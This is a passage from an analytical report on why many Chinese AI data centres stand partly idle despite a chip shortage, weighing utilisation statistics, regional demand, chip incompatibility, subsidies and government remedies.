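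The 11.7 billion yuan was probably the price of the October order alone, which had 20,480 chips. The other tender would then be for about 52,000 chips and cost roughly 29 billion yuan at the same price per chip. That 29 billion plus the 25.8 billion yuan limit on China Telecom's tender comes to about 55 billion, which matches the "more than 55 billion yuan" in an East Money headline about the two operators' purchases.

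China Mobile and China Telecom would together buy about 114,000 chips. If all of them are 950DTs, that is more than a third of the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, although many of the deliveries will probably fall in 2027. The operators will rent much of this capacity to other companies and decide who gets it and on what terms. An AI company that wants to train on Huawei's best chips could therefore rent them from a state-owned operator, but it also has to compete with the operators to buy its own.

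## Why many of the centres stand partly idle

In 2026 China's leading AI companies ran short of computing power while many of the country's centres left much of theirs unused. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model because it was running out of capacity. Liu Xihe reports that Alibaba's Eddie Wu told investors almost no card in the company's cloud servers was idle. Yet Chinese AI centres had about 3.8 billion card-hours available in 2025, and customers used only 1.4 billion of them.

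The unused capacity looks much larger than the shortage, but much of it does not suit the companies that need more. Guo cites a forecast that China will need about 2,577 EFLOPS of high-end AI computing in 2026, roughly 390 more than the 2,185 EFLOPS MIIT counted in June. If 63 per cent of that existing capacity stood idle, the idle part would be three and a half times the shortfall, but the published figures do not measure idle EFLOPS.

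### Three measures of use

| Measure | Figure | Period | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racks with equipment in them | 71.4% | June 2026 | MIIT |
| Card-hours used, as a share of those available | 36.8% | 2025 | CAICT |
| Average utilisation of AI chips | about 30% | 2025 | Research institute of the server maker Inspur |

A rack counts as occupied once it contains equipment, even if the equipment has never been switched on. A card-hour presumably counts as used when a customer has the chip for an hour, however hard the chip works. Chip utilisation is meant to show how busy the chips are. Guancha's essay lists two further measures: the share of a training cluster's work that remains after losses to waiting, failures and saving copies, and the share of capacity that brings in paid orders. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for a year but runs them half the time, all of that capacity counts as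 bringing in paid orders, even though chip utilisation is low.

The three national figures have different bases, so multiplying them together, which would give 8 per cent, is meaningless. The racks MIIT counts can hold ordinary servers, CAICT counts hours on AI chips, and Inspur's average may already include chips that nobody has rented. Multiplying them would count some idle chips two or three times.

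CAICT's figure also seems to cover only part of the country. A chip available all year provides 8,760 card-hours, so 3.8 billion card-hours correspond to about 434,000 chips. MIIT counted roughly 790 EFLOPS of AI computing in China in mid-2025. If 434,000 chips supplied all of it, each would be nearly twice as fast as an H100. CAICT probably counted capacity that operators offer to customers and left out many of the clusters that large companies keep for themselves. Those clusters are reportedly busy, so the national rate is probably higher than 36.8 per cent.

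### Slow chips and empty hours

Zhang Jin, who manages Tencent Cloud's solutions business, broke the 30 per cent down into two factors at a conference in Shanghai. Keji Sishao (2026), a pseudonymous columnist on Huxiu, gives the formula in *警惕算力泡沫*:

computing power delivered = rated computing power × speed factor × load factor

The speed factor describes how fast the chips run when they have work, and Zhang put the average at 0.6. The load factor describes how fully they are occupied, and averages 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 0.3, or 30 per cent. Raising only the load factor to 0.9 would lift the result to 54 per cent, and raising only the speed factor to 0.9 would lift it to 45 per cent. On Zhang's figures, either change would let the average centre do at least 50 per cent more work with the chips it has.

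Both factors are round numbers, and no published data supports them. A speed factor of 0.6 also looks too high if it means the share of a chip's theoretical speed, since Huawei's own engineers reached 52 per cent on Pangu Ultra after extensive tuning. Zhang may instead have compared the centres with a well-run system. Inspur's 30 per cent therefore confirms Zhang's figure only if both use the same baseline. Tencent sells cloud computing, so it benefits when other operators look inefficient.

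Tencent attributes the lost speed to three problems. Losing 0.1 per cent of the data packets in a network can cut the efficiency of a large training job by about half. In inference, small unused gaps build up in a chip's memory until a new request no longer fits, even though the memory is not full. Chips also sit idle as they alternate between prefill and decode. A skilled operator can reduce all three losses.

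### From announced to working capacity

Many of the largest figures include centres that do not exist yet. Liu Xihe reports 12.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in June 2026 in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, one of the most successful locations, but that total combines working and planned sites. The city had about 1.2 gigawatts online in 2025. Liu calls the difference a more than tenfold expansion, though most of it is still only planned.

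Envision allows 2 kilowatts per chip at its site in Ulanqab. At that rate, 12.5 gigawatts could power more than 6 million AI chips. Liu thinks SMIC can make 2.6 million chips a year for the whole country, so producing that many would take over two years. The buildings could therefore be ready long before the chips, even in a city where customers want computing capacity.

Signed deals can also take a long time to become working capacity. Guo reports that the leading commercial data centres let 70 to 80 per cent of their space in advance, but those leases provide no computing before the buildings open. Other deals have not reached a formal contract. Pingzhi Information, a digital-reading company that moved into computing, announced orders worth more than 2.2 billion yuan, but only three of the nine winning bids it had publicised had led to formal contracts, according to Keji Sishao.

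Guo contrasts China's 36.8 per cent with North America, where 1 per cent of data-centre space is expected to be vacant and customers have already leased 95 per cent of the capacity under construction. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a vacancy rate measures only whether space is rented, and the chips in a fully rented building may still be idle. It is fairer to compare the North American vacancy rate with China's rack occupancy, and that gap is still large.

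### JPMorgan's 80 per cent

The best-known claim about idle centres comes from JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), which cites estimates that up to 80 per cent of China's data centres may be idle. Its source is a March 2025 article in MIT Technology Review. According to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*, that article relied on Chinese publications, which had reported that up to 80 per cent of *new computing capacity* was unused.

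The bank therefore applied an upper estimate for new AI capacity to all data centres, more than a year later. Guancha's essay rightly objects that "data centre" covers ordinary server halls, cloud computing and supercomputers as well as AI centres, and that one percentage cannot describe them all. MIIT's rack figure also makes it very unlikely that four-fifths of the country's data centres are empty.

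JPMorganChase attributes the idleness to China's limited supply of advanced AI servers, whereas the reports it relies on described centres that had chips but lacked customers. AIwire (2025), summarising the same MIT Technology Review article, says that many builders knew little about AI and wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. Both problems exist, but more chips would fix only the shortage of chips. The 80 per cent figure may have been about right for some new centres in early 2025, but it is a poor estimate for the country in 2026.

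### Which centres are idle

Guo's figures by size show how much an average conceals.

| Size of centre | Share of capacity in use | Finances |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | 25–40% of server capacity | Six to eight years to recover the investment |
| Thousands of chips, leading projects | 60–85% | Very profitable |
| Thousands of chips, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% | Long-running losses |
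| Under 500 chips | – | Mostly losses, amid a price war |

The best medium-sized centres are busier than the largest ones because they serve both training and inference, so small jobs can fill the gaps between large ones. An operator preparing for a very large training run may have to leave thousands of chips idle until enough are free to start. Earning back the cost of a large cluster in time is also a problem, because owners commonly write off AI chips over five years.

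The brand of chip seems to matter even more. Guo describes the centres with Nvidia or Ascend chips as nearly full, and they have already sold their additional capacity. Some high-end cards are so scarce that their market value is still 70 per cent of their original price after five years of depreciation.

"Full" probably means fully booked, since a customer may rent chips by the month and leave them idle while waiting for data or the next experiment. Guo gives no utilisation figures by brand, but puts server use in clusters with 10,000 chips or more at 25 to 40 per cent, and many of those clusters must contain Nvidia or Ascend chips.

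If Guo is right about the brands, Huawei can fairly claim that customers find its machines usable. But full Ascend centres do not prove that the machines are competitive, because customers who cannot get Nvidia's chips have few alternatives. The pattern also supports the American analysts who see a shortage of chips, since customers would quickly use any additional good ones. It is also evidence that China could not relieve the shortage within months by managing its empty centres better. Better management could do more in the full centres, where raising a booked cluster's utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent would get a third more work from the same chips.

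Less common chips can also be kept busy. Wu's statement that almost no card is idle covers the chips Alibaba designs itself, and Sugon's cluster in Zhengzhou was fully loaded in its first week. But Alibaba writes its own software and has millions of customers, and Sugon's cluster serves a national network of researchers. A county investment company that buys an unfamiliar brand lacks these advantages.

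### Targets that reward building

Observers warned about idle centres well before the 80 per cent figure appeared. Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling* cites a Chinese publication's complaint that builders "blindly advanced" and overestimated demand. The Star's *Tech war* (October 2024) described mismatched chips and weak demand. It also cited an official finding that privately held servers used less than 5 per cent of their processors' capacity, but that figure covers ordinary processors, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

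Construction continued because local officials report what they build, not how much of it customers use. MIIT's 2023 plan encouraged this by setting numerical targets for each year to 2025. Liu argues that the empty racks come from carrying out the policy too faithfully. Beijing wanted self-reliance in computing, but that is hard to measure, so local governments put up buildings they could count.

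Subsidies have worked the same way. Hunan province pays 10 per cent of the equipment and software costs of AI centres with more than 50 PFLOPS, up to 20 million yuan, Keji Sishao reports. About 63 Ascend 910C chips would reach that threshold in a 16-bit format. The terms, as reported, depend on how much computing power the owner installs and do not mention how much customers use.

The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* (2026) blames competition between local governments for speculative building and fragmented infrastructure. Liu gives recent examples. In July 2026 builders in Qingyang, a city in Gansu, started a 5.1 billion yuan centre whose first phase has 8,860 racks. That month Jinan, in Shandong, was planning a network on the scale of 100,000 chips. In Guangzhou, work on another centre stopped at the start of the year after the company behind it ran out of money.

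This is the most convincing explanation for centres that opened without customers. It does not explain why some later found customers, so the other causes depend on what each centre can offer.

### Distance from customers

Western provinces have far more AI computing than local demand for it, according to Guo's figures.

| Region | Share of AI computing | Estimated share of demand |
|---|---|---|
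| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Centre | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

Guo and the Economic Daily both argue that network delay keeps western centres from serving eastern users. Data from some regions takes up to 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, while the most demanding services need it within 5. Driverless cars that depend on a remote computer could not tolerate such a delay.

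Most AI work can tolerate an extra 100 milliseconds of delay. DeepSeek's median user already waits 277 milliseconds for the first token, so the addition would be noticeable but tolerable, and training and overnight data processing are even less sensitive. Most of the delay must come from indirect routes and busy equipment, which network operators can improve, rather than from distance. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so in 100 milliseconds it could travel 10,000 kilometres and back.

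Ulanqab is in the west too, and DeepSeek, ByteDance and Alibaba have gone there. Liu attributes this to cheap power, proximity to Beijing and a supportive local government. Distance puts remote centres at a disadvantage, but it cannot explain most of the idle capacity. On a rough calculation, if each region served only its own demand and the national utilisation rate were 36.8 per cent, western centres would use about 12 per cent of their capacity, and eastern centres would use only about half, despite being close to customers.

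### Planned for training, needed for inference

Cities that rushed to build in 2023 and 2024 expected companies to train many models. According to Guancha's essay, DeepSeek's success showed many companies that they could use or adapt an existing model instead. Guo says training now accounts for only a quarter of AI computing.

CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) gives a lower estimate of how far this shift has gone. It says that more than 70 per cent of demand still comes from training, and that inference will take over that share in future. But a footnote cites a forecast by the research firm IDC that training would make up only 27.4 per cent of China's AI computing in 2025. That is close to Guo's figure, so the shift has probably gone further than CAICT's main text suggests.

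The chips are still useful after the change in demand, because a chip that can train a model can also run one, but customers now need a different service. A laboratory that trains models may be happy to rent bare servers and install its own software. A company that wants to run a customer-service assistant would rather pay for tokens, and expects the operator to supply the model, spread requests across the servers and fix faults at night. CAICT notes that renting out racks or bare servers no longer meets these needs.

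Demand for tokens is growing very quickly, but a few companies serve most of it. CAICT reports that China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, and that ByteDance's Doubao models alone processed over 120 trillion. If both figures count tokens in the same way, ByteDance handled about 85 per cent of the total. Large internet companies run their own clusters, so the growth in AI use brings little work to small centres in distant cities.

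### Chips that are hard to pool

A national network could in principle combine the spare capacity of many small centres, but CAICT identifies incompatible chips as one of the main obstacles. The 2.4 billion card-hours that went unused in 2025 are equivalent to about 274,000 chips running all year, slightly more than the 256,000 in the largest cluster Huawei said it was deploying in September 2026. But nobody could train a leading model on the idle chips, because they are scattered among different owners and brands rather than in large, well-connected groups of identical chips, which are scarce.

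Smaller jobs could use this capacity, since each can run on one type of chip in one place, but the obstacles are partly commercial. The Economic Daily points out that centres with different owners have no trusted way to measure and bill for the work they do for one another. A centre in Gansu may have the chips that a company in Shanghai needs for a week, but the two would have to agree on what counts as a card-hour and who pays when a job fails.

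The problems of poor operation and unfamiliar chips also make each other worse. The chipmaker's engineers rescued the unnamed centre described by the Economic Daily, and large makers can give important customers such help. But a small chipmaker cannot send a team to every county that bought a few hundred cards, and the local operator rarely has anyone who can do the same work.

### What idle centres lose

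One western centre with about 1,000 chips had filled less than half of its racks and was using less than 30 per cent of the capacity of the installed servers, or less than 15 per cent of its planned capacity. It cost more than 30 million yuan a year to run, according to Guancha's essay, which takes the case from Science and Technology Daily. If the centre was planned for 1,000 chips, each card-hour that customers used cost over 22 yuan to provide, compared with about 3.4 yuan at full use. China Unicom's subsidiary in Qinghai budgeted 19.6 yuan per card-hour for its rented cluster, so this centre would lose money even at that price.

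Keji Sishao says that many small western operators are below the 70 per cent utilisation they need to break even. Sinnet, a larger data-centre company, lost about 759 million yuan in 2025, when it added a record 26,000 racks and had only around 60 per cent of its racks in use. Sinnet also rents out ordinary data-centre space, so its loss does not come only from AI. Paratera, which sells computing services, reported using 90 to 95 per cent of its capacity in 2025 and earned 1.02 billion yuan in revenue from it.

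Hu Rong, who heads a state computing company in the city of Wuhu, warned against speculating in AI chips as if they were houses, because new chips soon make old ones obsolete. Some five-year-old cards still resell at high prices, so this has not yet happened to the best brands. But unpopular chips lose value whether or not anyone uses them.

### What the government has tried

The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, tightened the rules for building data centres in October 2025. In principle, nobody may now build a large one outside the national computing hubs, and the agency encourages small, inefficient centres to merge. The rule addresses duplication between cities, but Qingyang, which is inside a hub, could still start another large centre. Jinan is outside the hubs and was still planning a very large project nine months later, though the project may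 combine existing sites, which the rule would allow.

Several local governments now subsidise users through computing vouchers, which the Economic Daily prefers to subsidies for builders:

- Hubei province offered 50 million yuan of vouchers in 2025, covering 10 per cent of a customer's computing costs.
- Wuhu sets aside 100 million yuan a year.
- Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, offers 20 million yuan a year.

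These sums are small. Hubei's vouchers could support 500 million yuan of spending. At the price in the Qinghai tender, that would buy about 26 million card-hours, or 1 per cent of the hours that went unused nationally in 2025. Some of that spending would have happened anyway. A 10 per cent discount is unlikely to persuade a company to rewrite its software for an unfamiliar chip, though it may help a small company that can already use the chips on offer.

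The most ambitious remedy is national scheduling, which would let customers find and use spare chips anywhere in the country. The national monitoring platform now covers about 70 per cent of China's AI computing, according to Keji Sishao. Renting chips to strangers is much harder than monitoring them, and a separate national platform for sharing capacity has gathered just over 100 EFLOPS, about 5 per cent of the country's total in March 2026, according to CAICT. The government wants the public capacity of leading computing companies connected by the end of 2026, and nearly all public computing power by 2028.

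Some local platforms are already working. Shenzhen's platform has connected more than 130 pools of computing resources around the country, with over 17 EFLOPS of AI computing. A start-up that grew out of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology used it to train a model on chips in Guizhou, so distance need not prevent training. In Sichuan, China Mobile connected 540 PFLOPS to the regional platform, and more than ten customers have ordered through it. CAICT does not report whether either platform raised the utilisation of the centres it connected.

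The American rule on remote access may bring customers to the idle centres sooner than any Chinese policy does. Liu reports that investment in computing centres in the Malaysian state of Johor has reached $49 billion, a third of it Chinese, and that Chinese companies rent computing power abroad partly because foreign centres have better chips. They did so while domestic centres stood partly idle, which suggests they did not consider those centres good substitutes. If many overseas centres fail to get American licences by the February deadline, some of this work will have to return to China, and even centres with unpopular chips may find customers.
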